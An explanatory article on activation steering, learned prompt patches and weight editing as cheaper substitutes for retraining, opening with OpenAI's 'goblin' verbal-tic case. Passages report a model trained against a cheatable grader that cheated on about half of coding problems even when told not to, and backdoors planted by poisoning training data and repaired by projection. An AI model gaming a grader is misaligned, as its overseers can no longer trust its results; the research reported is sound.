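# How durable are activation steering patches as a substitute for retraining?

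## Fixing one bad habit in a finished model

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Developers can use it to correct one specific fault, such as flattery, needless refusals or a verbal tic, in a model that is otherwise acceptable. The older remedy is to train the model further until the fault goes away. Steering is quicker and cheaper, and developers can switch it off. Whether it can replace retraining depends on how well the correction lasts.

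### The goblin case

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that a new model, GPT-5.1, was overfamiliar. OpenAI searched for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

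The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the "Nerdy" one added instructions before the conversation to act as a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

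The habit came from training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. One of the scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that score tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI used the score only when the Nerdy text was present, but as mentions of these creatures increased with that text, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

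Some of these answers then became examples for later training, since developers often reuse a model's outputs this way. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

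Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the habit at once, and the company added a rule to the standing instructions that Codex gives the model. The rule, quoted by Willison (2026), banned talk of goblins, the other creatures on OpenAI's list and animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo reported in *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* that the rule appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI had changed the prompt rather than used steering, and the habit stayed in the model. For users who wanted the creatures back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the rule. The company gave no figure for how well the rule worked.

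OpenAI therefore used two kinds of remedy. Correcting the reward and the data addresses the source of the habit, but it helps only models that have not yet gone through that training. The prompt took effect on a finished model immediately but left the learned tendency in place. Developers can also steer the model, make a small calculated edit to its weights, train it briefly, or add a patch that a computer learns rather than one a person writes. These options fall between a prompt and a new training run, and they differ in which part of the model they change.

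### What there is to change

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta). After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

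Weights are the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. They fill the matrices by which each layer multiplies its inputs, and Llama-2-7B has about seven billion of them. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each token at each layer. In simplified form, if *h* is the list of activations for a token when it reaches a layer, that layer does this:

new *h* = old *h* + *f*(old *h*)

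Here *f* is the layer's own computation, which uses its weights and draws on earlier tokens. Each layer adds its result to what it received, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A steering patch adds another term to this sum at a layer the developer chooses. The weights do not change, and the effect ends when the developer stops adding the term.

Training, unlike steering, changes a model's weights. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to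 produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Either method can introduce bad habits. SFT copies whatever the examples contain, including tics, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two small matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, as in Llama-2-7B, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The developer can keep *B* and *A* in a separate file or permanently add their product to *W*.

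### A patch made of learned numbers

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed "safety policy patching", by analogy with the small updates that software companies release between major versions. The patch is a sequence of 50 embeddings that correspond to no real words, placed in front of the user's text. For Llama-2-7B, that is about 0.2 million numbers, or 0.003% of the model. Because the patch sits at the input, it influences the activations of everything after it, but unlike steering, it adds nothing directly to the residual stream at a later layer.

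Making the patch requires a safer model to imitate. The researchers first ran SFT on the safer model's answers, changing only the 50 embeddings. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one, with no separate reward model. The better answer in each pair came from the safer model and the worse one from the model being repaired. For the work on toxic language, they kept a pair only if the two toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.3 and the better answer scored no higher than 0.5. Both stages were necessary, because SFT alone left toxicity close to where it started, and DPO alone reduced it but made the text less fluent.

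The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. The written instruction was "Generate safe responses." The last two columns come from ATTAQ, a set of prompts not used to train the patch.

| Model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned patch | ATTAQ, no patch | ATTAQ, learned patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 84.2 | 5.8 |
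| Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 80.8 | 17.5 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

The learned patch did far better than the written instruction, but the comparison somewhat favored the patch. Both Llama models were base models with little training in following instructions, so their results are a poor guide to how well a written rule works in a product like Codex.

Arif and colleagues also trained LoRA matrices for Llama-2-7B on the same data. At rank 16, LoRA reduced average toxicity to 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the patch. But it needed 40 million trained parameters and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. A developer can avoid that slowdown by adding the product of the LoRA matrices to the model's weights. The patch fits in a 4.71-megabyte file, while a full copy of the model is about 13 gigabytes. For a vendor that has many customers and may want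 to withdraw the fix later, these advantages can outweigh a small difference in toxicity.

### Four tests of durability

A fix that keeps toxicity low at release may not last. Users will send prompts that the developer didn't try, and the model may be trained further. The fix may also have to be removed if it damages something else, and if it only hides the fault, it can leave the cause in place for the next model. Each of these possibilities needs a separate test.

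The test on new inputs measures whether a fix still works under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those used to build it. ATTAQ is a modest example, since it still measures toxic answers to single prompts. Harder versions change the language, the length of the conversation or the instructions that precede it. OpenAI's goblin rule was part of Codex's prompt, so it could not affect GPT-5.5 in products without that prompt.

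For further fine-tuning, the useful measure is preservation, the share of a fix's original effect that remains after more training. If the fault occurs at rate *a* without the fix, *b* with it, and *c* after the extra training, then

preservation = (*a* − *c*) / (*a* − *b*)

In one experiment, Arif and colleagues trained a patch against toxicity on Llama-2-7B, then trained the same patch further against gender bias. The toxic rate was 100% without a patch, 43% after the first round of training and 58% after the second. The patch therefore kept 42 of its original 57 percentage points of reduction, or about 74%. Mixing old toxicity examples into the second round did not change the toxic rate that followed it. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout. Fine-tuning the model underneath an existing patch is a different problem, because the patch then has to work on activations it wasn't designed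 for.

Side effects are easy to miss when the main measure looks good. The patch against gender bias on Vicuna-7B, another open model, cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 31% to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a reference model, rose only from 6.8 to 7.4, so the writing was still fluent. But neither score measures whether the text stays on the prompt's topic. When the researchers asked the patched model to continue one sentence about a friend who likes gray and another about a friend who likes collecting, it produced the same stock description of a sociable person who enjoys traveling. The unpatched model had written about gray and collecting.

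The last test concerns audits, which are deliberate searches for faults in a model, either by testing its behavior or by examining its internals. Someone who audited GPT-5.5 only through Codex, with the goblin rule in place, might find few goblins and conclude that training had gone well. That mistake would be easy to catch, because the rule was in plain English and anyone could delete it. Fifty learned embeddings or a steering vector cannot be read that way, so an auditor who does not know that such a patch is active could conclude that the model lacks a fault that the patch is only suppressing.

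A fix can pass one of these tests and fail another because measuring how often a fault occurs in one setting does not identify its cause. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. An explicit instruction to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same instruction. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat. The trained model cheated on 49.8% of problems under its training prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. These two results suggest that a written rule may remove most of a trained habit or none of it.

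Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the goblin habit. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to use the word "goblin", each under a different opening instruction, and then tested each copy under the other instructions. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model used the word in 60.1% of answers under that instruction and in 50.5% under the others. With some more distinctive training instructions, the habit stayed mostly under the instruction used in training. Across four behaviors, habits tended to spread further when the training instruction produced activations close to those the model has with no special instruction (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). The habit also spread more when the researchers first taught it with no special instruction and then again under a specific one. This reduced the average gap between that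 instruction and the others from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. OpenAI's models had a comparable history, in which training rewarded creature words under one personality and the words then appeared in the general training examples.

To locate the habit, the researchers ran each goblin-trained model under its own training instruction and replaced its residual stream, at one layer and a few token positions, with the residual stream of the model before fine-tuning. Where the habit had stayed local, replacing the activations at the opening instruction removed much of it. In the copy trained as a helpful assistant, that replacement did little, and replacing the activations at the fixed tokens that mark the start of the reply had a larger effect. A patch that acts at only one of those places could therefore remove much of the habit from one model and barely affect another, even if both mentioned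 goblins equally often before the patch.

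## How a steering patch is built and applied

To build a steering patch, a developer collects text that shows the fault and comparable text that does not, runs both sets through the model, and subtracts the average activations for one set from those for the other. The result is a vector that represents a direction in activation space. The developer then chooses a layer and a strength, and the software that runs the model applies the vector at that layer as it processes each token. The developer can also write some patches permanently into the weights.

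### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Suppose a model's answers are too long. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, looked for a direction that would shorten the answers of five open models. They wrote prompts that invite long answers, such as a request to explain the stock market, and ran them with and without an added instruction to be very brief. For each prompt they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, where the model has read everything and is about to answer. At each layer they then computed the difference of means:

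*v* = (average *h* over *D*⁺) − (average *h* over *D*⁻)

*d* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

*D*⁺ is the set of prompts with the feature, here the request for brevity, and *D*⁻ is the set without it. Dividing *v* by its length ‖*v*‖ gives *d*, which has length 1, so the developer can choose the strength separately. Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (2.2, 1.6) with some fault and (1, 0) without it, then *v* is (1.2, 1.6), its length is 2, and *d* is (0.6, 0.8).

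Because both sets contain the same questions about the stock market, the subtraction largely cancels the subject matter and leaves the difference in requested length. Anything else that differs consistently between the sets also ends up in *d*. If a developer contrasts flattering answers with plain ones, and the flattering answers are also longer, subtracting the resulting vector may make the model's answers shorter as well as less flattering.

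Matched examples take work to write. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automates this for any dataset with known answers. In one version, the model is run on the training questions, and those it gets wrong are kept. Each goes into one set with the correct answer and into the other with the model's wrong answer. If the model answers that London is the capital of France, the question is paired with "Paris" in one set and "London" in the other. The process takes about 100 seconds. Across three open models, vectors built this way raised accuracy by 34.8% on two alignment tests, one for truthfulness and one for sycophancy. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the gains were small or inconsistent for two of the three models. These vectors are therefore better suited to correcting a habit than to supplying knowledge the model lacks.

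### Choosing the place and the strength

The difference of means gives one candidate vector per layer, so the developer has to choose a layer and where within it to steer. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues for steering after the whole layer. In one Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the layer's full output, so a patch on the MLP alone misses much of what the layer passes on. Cui and Chen also obtained their strongest and most stable results in the residual stream.

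An early patch against false answers acted on a smaller part of the model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered selected attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. A walkthrough of the method, IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, uses LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads. From 797 questions it takes 2,539 correct and 3,252 incorrect answers, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, on each head's activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best head allows 79.7% accuracy, while most are close to the 50% expected by chance. The patch acts on the best 48 heads and adds this to each:

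α × σ × *d*

Here *d* is that head's own difference of means, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along *d*. The strength α is 15 standard deviations, so it can't be compared directly with the strength used in a method that adds multiples of *d* alone.

Li and colleagues raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also found that making the model more truthful made it somewhat less helpful, and that the strength setting controlled this tradeoff. A developer choosing the strength therefore has to consider helpfulness as well as the fault being corrected.

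Researchers looking for the best setting usually measure both the intended effect and the side effects. Cui and Chen try different layers and strengths on a validation set, separate from the examples used to build the vector, and measure the final result on a third set. To shorten answers, Glass and colleagues ran an automated search of 200 trials for settings that reduced length while keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence low on ordinary prompts. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Among the best compromises, they chose the one with the lowest divergence that still cut length by more than 35%. Averaged over the five models, answers to test prompts that already asked for brevity fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. They gave each layer its own strength in the search because full strength in every layer had produced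 degenerate text in early trials.

A steering vector may work only within a narrow range of strengths. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, rescaled vectors that they had trained to produce nine behaviors in 18 models. At least 90% of the effect remained between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained strength, and half remained between 0.61 and 1.86 times. A vector stops producing the target behavior if it is scaled too far in either direction.

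### Addition and projection

The simplest way to apply the vector is to add a fixed multiple of it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The patch makes the same change to every activation at the chosen place, whatever the activation already contains.

Projection removes only the amount of the feature that is present:

*h*′ = *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*)

The term *d*ᵀ*h* is the number you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far *h* extends along *d*. For *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so projection subtracts 2*d*, or (1.2, 1.6), from *h* and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The table compares projection with subtracting a constant, for one activation that contains the feature and one that does not.

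| Activation *h* | Amount of feature, *d*ᵀ*h* | Projection | Subtract *d* | Subtract 2*d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.2, −1.4) | (−0.4, −2.2) |

Subtracting *d* removes only half of the feature from the faulty activation, leaving 1 unit. It also lowers the healthy activation's feature value from 0 to −1, a change as large as that activation's length. Subtracting 2*d* corrects the faulty activation completely but lowers the healthy one to −2. No single constant suits both, and most of what a deployed model processes may never have needed the fix. Projection corrects the faulty activation and leaves the healthy one unchanged.

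*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) makes the same case for social bias, which varies in degree between inputs. Its method scales the vector by λ times the input's component along that vector. Setting λ to −1 gives the projection formula above.

*Angular Steering* (2025) treats both addition and projection as rotations, provided that the length of the activation stays fixed. Projection always turns an activation to 90 degrees from *d*, while the angle after addition depends on the strength and on the original activation. In the table, subtracting *d* turns the faulty activation from about 27 degrees to 45, which is short of the neutral 90. It turns the healthy one from 90 degrees to 135, which is well past neutral and toward the opposite of the feature.

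Projection can shift ordinary activations away from their usual values, because it sets their component along *d* to zero even when that component is normally nonzero. In the earlier example, the average activation without the fault was (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along *d* that projection would remove. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) avoids this by first removing from *v* its component along the ordinary average. In the example, this changes *v* from (1.2, 1.6) to (0, 1.6), so *d* becomes (0, 1). Projection along this new direction leaves the average ordinary activation unchanged, though individual activations can still move.

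### Learned vectors and sparse autoencoders

A difference of means is a guess about which direction controls a behavior, because the way activations differ when the behavior is present may not be the change that best produces or prevents it. A developer can instead train the vector directly. In the simple implementation from *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), each layer gets a vector of zeros as long as the activation. The model adds this vector to the layer's output, and training adjusts its values.

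Gröger and colleagues trained such vectors on example answers, one per layer, with the model's weights frozen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained vectors scored an average of 0.68 for producing the target behavior, compared with 0.17 for the best of three kinds of extracted vector, one of which was the difference of means. The gap was smaller, 0.45 to 0.20, for traits such as answering in a given language, persona or format, which are the closest match to a fault in tone or style. All nine experiments tested whether the model could be made to do something new, not whether it could be made to stop a bad habit. Training also requires suitable example answers, and the vector can learn any other pattern they contain, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

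Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, are active on a recognizable kind of text, such as repeated patterns. A developer who finds a feature that is active whenever the fault appears can steer with it and doesn't need contrasting prompts.

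Adding one feature's direction can still increase other features in later layers. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) therefore fits a linear formula that predicts how any steering vector will change all the features, and uses it to find a vector that raises the chosen feature with few side effects. The method also subtracts a component that is the same for every chosen feature. Steering with that component alone made the text more coherent at moderate strengths but sharply less coherent at higher ones. Part of the method's benefit may therefore come from this subtraction rather than from more precise targeting.

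### Steering only when the fault appears

Conditional steering uses a detector to apply the correction only when the fault is present, which should do less harm than adding it constantly. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Llama-3.3-70B, describes one version. A classifier learns to tell whether activations come from honest or dishonest answers. Its weights supply the steering direction, and its decision boundary determines which activations receive the correction.

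Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual setting in place of an on-off switch. Their method, DSAS, computes a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer, and mixes the original activation with the steered one, *T*(*h*):

*h*′ = (1 − *g*) × *h* + *g* × *T*(*h*)

When *T* adds a constant vector, this becomes *h*′ = *h* + *g*α*d*. If a detector gave *g* = 0.95 for the faulty activation in the table and 0.05 for the healthy one, subtracting *gd* would give (1.43, 0.24) for the faulty activation and (0.77, −0.64) for the healthy one, which now barely moves.

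To train the detector against toxic language, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labeled which words made a sentence toxic. Each average contained thousands of numbers, so with only 64 sentences, a classifier could have separated the two groups perfectly using meaningless differences. The researchers therefore reduced each average to its five main components before training a logistic classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier's estimated probability that an activation belongs with the toxic group is *g*. The researchers used another 32 sentences, which showed the desired behavior, to help build the steering vector.

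The choice of harmless sentences depends on how broad the desired behavior is. If it is broad, such as producing any non-toxic text, the same sentences can serve as examples of both the desired behavior and the behavior to preserve. If it is narrow, such as giving one stock reply, the harmless sentences must cover a much wider range of text, or the model may start giving that reply to unrelated questions.

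The researchers compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity as a percentage.

| Model | No patch | Constant addition | Addition with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
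| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

Much of the gain comes from steering harder when steering is needed. CAST, an earlier method that either steers or doesn't, reached 11.1% on the largest of these models. MERA, which scales the correction by an activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, reached 15.3%.

To demonstrate steering without offensive text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered models away from bananas. They gave a model the opening of an unrelated story about an old man in a forest with two sons. With constant addition, the model continued it as a programmer's account of creating a "User" class. With DSAS, it continued with a story about an old man and his children, even at twice the strength. The result was less convincing on a prompt that did mention bananas. Constant addition failed to remove the word, while the same vector with DSAS removed it but produced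 nonsense about a text file.

A conditional patch also depends on how well its classifier works. If the classifier cannot separate the two groups, *g* stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the correction, which is the same as constant addition at a lower strength. If the classifier misses an unfamiliar form of the fault, the patch barely corrects it.

### Writing the patch into the weights

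A developer can make projection permanent with a short calculation. The attention and MLP parts of a layer each finish by multiplying a list of numbers *z* by a weight matrix *W*, and they add the product *Wz* to the residual stream. Projection removes the part of this product that lies along *d*:

*Wz* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*Wz*) = (*W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*)*z*

The right-hand side is an ordinary matrix multiplied by *z*. The developer can therefore compute that matrix once and store it in place of *W*:

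*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

Here *dd*ᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two entries of *d*. For *d* = (0.6, 0.8), its rows are (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). If the columns of *W* are the two activations from the earlier table, (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), then *W* writes the faulty activation into the residual stream when *z* is (1, 0) and the healthy one when *z* is (0, 1). After the edit, both columns are (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to *d*, so the matrix can no longer write anything along *d* for any *z*.

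The feature disappears completely only if the developer edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, normally the token embedding and each layer's attention and MLP output matrices. Editing the weights of a single layer is weaker than applying the projection at that layer during inference, because the projection also removes what earlier layers have written.

Glass and colleagues give a version with adjustable strength:

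*W*′ = *W* − *a*(*dd*ᵀ*W*), with *a* between 0 and 1

At *a* = 0.5, the edit turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), as subtracting *d* did, but it leaves (0.8, −0.6) unchanged. Replacing the minus sign with a plus amplifies the feature, which is how they embedded brevity. Amplification multiplies what is already there, so unlike constant addition, it cannot introduce a feature into an activation that has none.

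Kim and colleagues used embedded projection to repair models with backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data so that a hidden trigger in the prompt sets off an unwanted response. The method works only if the trigger is already known. The researchers compared activations with and without the trigger to get a direction, then edited layers 12 to 34 in order, measuring the activations again after each layer because every edit changes what later layers receive. They also adjusted the edits to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests. After the repair, attacks meant to make the model insert malicious code had a success rate of 0%, and the model needed no extra computation when it ran.

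### Why constant addition needs a bias

Editing a weight matrix cannot reproduce constant addition. The edited matrix *W*′ would have to satisfy *W*′*z* = *Wz* + α*d* for every *z*, but when *z* is all zeros, the left side is zero and the right side is α*d*. Glass and colleagues therefore say that constant addition cannot be absorbed into weights.

A steering patch can be stored as a bias, which is a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds after multiplying its input *z* by a matrix *W*. With the bias set to α*d*, the layer computes *Wz* + α*d*. But most current models have no bias to set. Of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues examined, 13 had no bias terms. The other five, all from the Qwen2.5 family, had them only inside attention, so none of the 18 had one at the output of the MLP or of the whole layer. The developer therefore has to add new parameters, and the software that loads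 the model has to support them.

The *honest_llama_7B* model, downloadable from Hugging Face, has the correction for false answers built in permanently, at the original settings of 48 heads and strength 15. The correction adds a constant *s* to the head activations *z* just before the output matrix *W*. Since *W*(*z* + *s*) = *Wz* + *Ws*, adding a fixed bias of *Ws* has the same effect. A conditional patch can't be built in this way because its detector's output varies nonlinearly with the activations, which neither an edited matrix nor a fixed bias can reproduce.

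### Keeping the patch separate or embedding it

A patch that stays outside the weights is easy to undo. In IBM's toolkit, the developer restores the original model by running it with an empty list of controls. How to undo an embedded patch depends on its type. A new bias can be set back to zero. A developer who knows *d* and *a* can also reverse partial suppression, apart from rounding error. Full projection destroys information. In the example above, the two columns of *W*′ are identical, so the developer can't tell from them that one used to be (2, 1). To undo the projection, the developer has to keep the original weights or save the part that the edit removed, which is one row of 4,096 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

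Neither form adds much computation. Embedded projection adds none, because the edited matrix is the same size as the original. The DSAS detector takes 2*n* + 2 arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer, where *n* is the length of the activation. For Llama-2-7B that is 8,194 operations, compared with roughly 400 million for the layer itself. Cui and Chen put the storage for a 7-billion-parameter model's vector at under 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a typical file of LoRA matrices. The larger practical drawback of a separate patch is that the serving software must let the developer change activations partway through the computation, and every system that runs the model needs both the vector and the code to apply it.

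Whether the patch is separate or embedded in the weights also determines who can switch it off. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it alone decides whether a separate patch is active. It can apply the patch to one product and not another using a single copy of the weights, or give users a switch, as OpenAI did when it published a command to start Codex without the goblin rule. Once the company releases the weights for download, a separate patch works only for people who choose to install it. An embedded patch is included in the download, and users who don't want it need the original weights or must counteract it some other way, such as by further training.

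A separate patch is usually the better choice for a fault such as wordiness in a hosted product, because the developer can adjust or withdraw it without replacing the model. Glass and colleagues also prefer it wherever the software allows, since a developer who later fine-tunes the model can compute a new vector from the new activations. Embedding the patch makes more sense for open models and for systems that cannot run extra code, but the developer must get the direction and strength right before release.

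## How weight editing and fine-tuning make the same kind of fix

Weight editing and fine-tuning change the matrices that produce a model's activations, so both add something to the residual stream, as steering does. Steering adds the same vector to every activation it reaches, whereas a change Δ to a weight matrix adds Δ*z*, which varies with the matrix's input *z*. Weight editors calculate Δ from a formula or a trained network, while fine-tuning finds it by gradually adjusting the weights on examples.

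### Editing a stored fact

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that can change thousands of a model's factual answers at once, such as making it answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball instead of basketball. MEMIT is a "locate-then-edit" method, which first finds the layers that matter for recalling a fact and then calculates a change to their weights. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative of these methods.

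MEMIT treats the output matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The input is a key that identifies a subject, and the output is a value that adds information about that subject to the residual stream. For the Jordan fact, the key is the input at the last token of his name. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 add most of this information.

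MEMIT first searches for the right value, a vector that makes the model predict "baseball" when added to the residual stream at the last token of Jordan's name in layer 8. During the search, it puts random text in front of the prompt so that the vector works in more than one context. This is the same as training a steering vector, except that the vector acts on one token and changes one fact. MEMIT then changes the weights so that the MLPs add the vector whenever they receive Jordan's key.

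The change also has to leave other facts alone. Let *K*₀ be a matrix whose columns are the old keys, and *K*₁ a matrix whose columns are the keys to edit. *V*₁ holds the values the developer wants for *K*₁, and *W* is the weight matrix before the edit. The shortfall, *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁, is the difference between the wanted values and the current ones. MEMIT chooses the Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

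‖Δ*K*₀‖² + ‖Δ*K*₁ − *R*‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The left-hand term is the disturbance to old facts, and the right-hand term is the part of the requested change that the edit fails to make. This is a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *C*₀ = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ

For example, if each key were a single number, the new key were 1, and the squares of the old keys added up to 3, then Δ would be *R*/(3 + 1), so the edit would make only a quarter of the requested change. If the squares added up to 0.25 instead, it would make 80% of the change. Real keys have thousands of entries, but the edit is still weaker in directions that the old keys use more heavily.

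Nobody has a list of a model's old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C*₀ by running ordinary text through the model, averaging *kk*ᵀ over the keys *k* that occur, and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old facts more but weakens the edit. They also spread the change over several layers. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing vector, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. After editing each layer, they measure the activations again, because the change affects later layers.

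Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J's weights to insert 10,000 facts. The edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edit.

### Two other ways to calculate an edit

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so a large batch of edits can still damage what the model knew. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the balance with a constraint. Their method multiplies the edit by a matrix *P* that removes every part of it that would act on the old keys:

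Δ*PK*₀ = 0, so (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

Mathematicians call the set of edits that satisfy this condition a null space. If all the old keys lie along (1, 0), for example, *P* changes an edit's row from (3, 2) to (0, 2). The edit then adds 0 to the output for the old key (5, 0), leaving it unchanged, and adds 2 to the output for a new key of (1, 1).

Because *P* now protects the old keys, AlphaEdit can drop *C*₀ from the formula. In its place go a term that keeps the edit small and another that protects facts edited earlier:

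Δ*P* = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

Here *K*ₚ holds the keys from previous edits, and *I* is the identity matrix. A developer computes *P* once per edited layer, usually from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and can reuse it for every later edit.

The protection is only approximate. Real keys have at least a small component along every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused when the old keys' total along it (an eigenvalue of *C*₀) is below 0.01. Facts outside the Wikipedia sample may also have keys that *P* does not protect. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the score for neighboring facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5 to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 with MEMIT.

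*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents MEND, an older method that trains a small network to produce the edit. The developer supplies one question and the desired answer, then computes the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would move each weight. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns that exact question but misses rephrasings and changes its answers to unrelated questions. MEND's network turns the gradient into a more precise edit.

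A gradient for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, too many for a small network to take as input. But for a single token, the gradient always equals δ*u*ᵀ, where *u* is the matrix's input and δ represents how its output should change. The network therefore needs only δ and *u*, which together contain 8,192 numbers. It returns adjusted versions of both, and the edit is their product multiplied by a learned step size.

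Mitchell and colleagues train the network on many practice edits. Each has a question to correct ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?"), a rephrasing ("Who is the UK PM?") and an unrelated question ("What team does Messi play for?"). The training loss is

*c* × (−log *p*(correct answer to the rephrasing)) + KL(original model, edited model)

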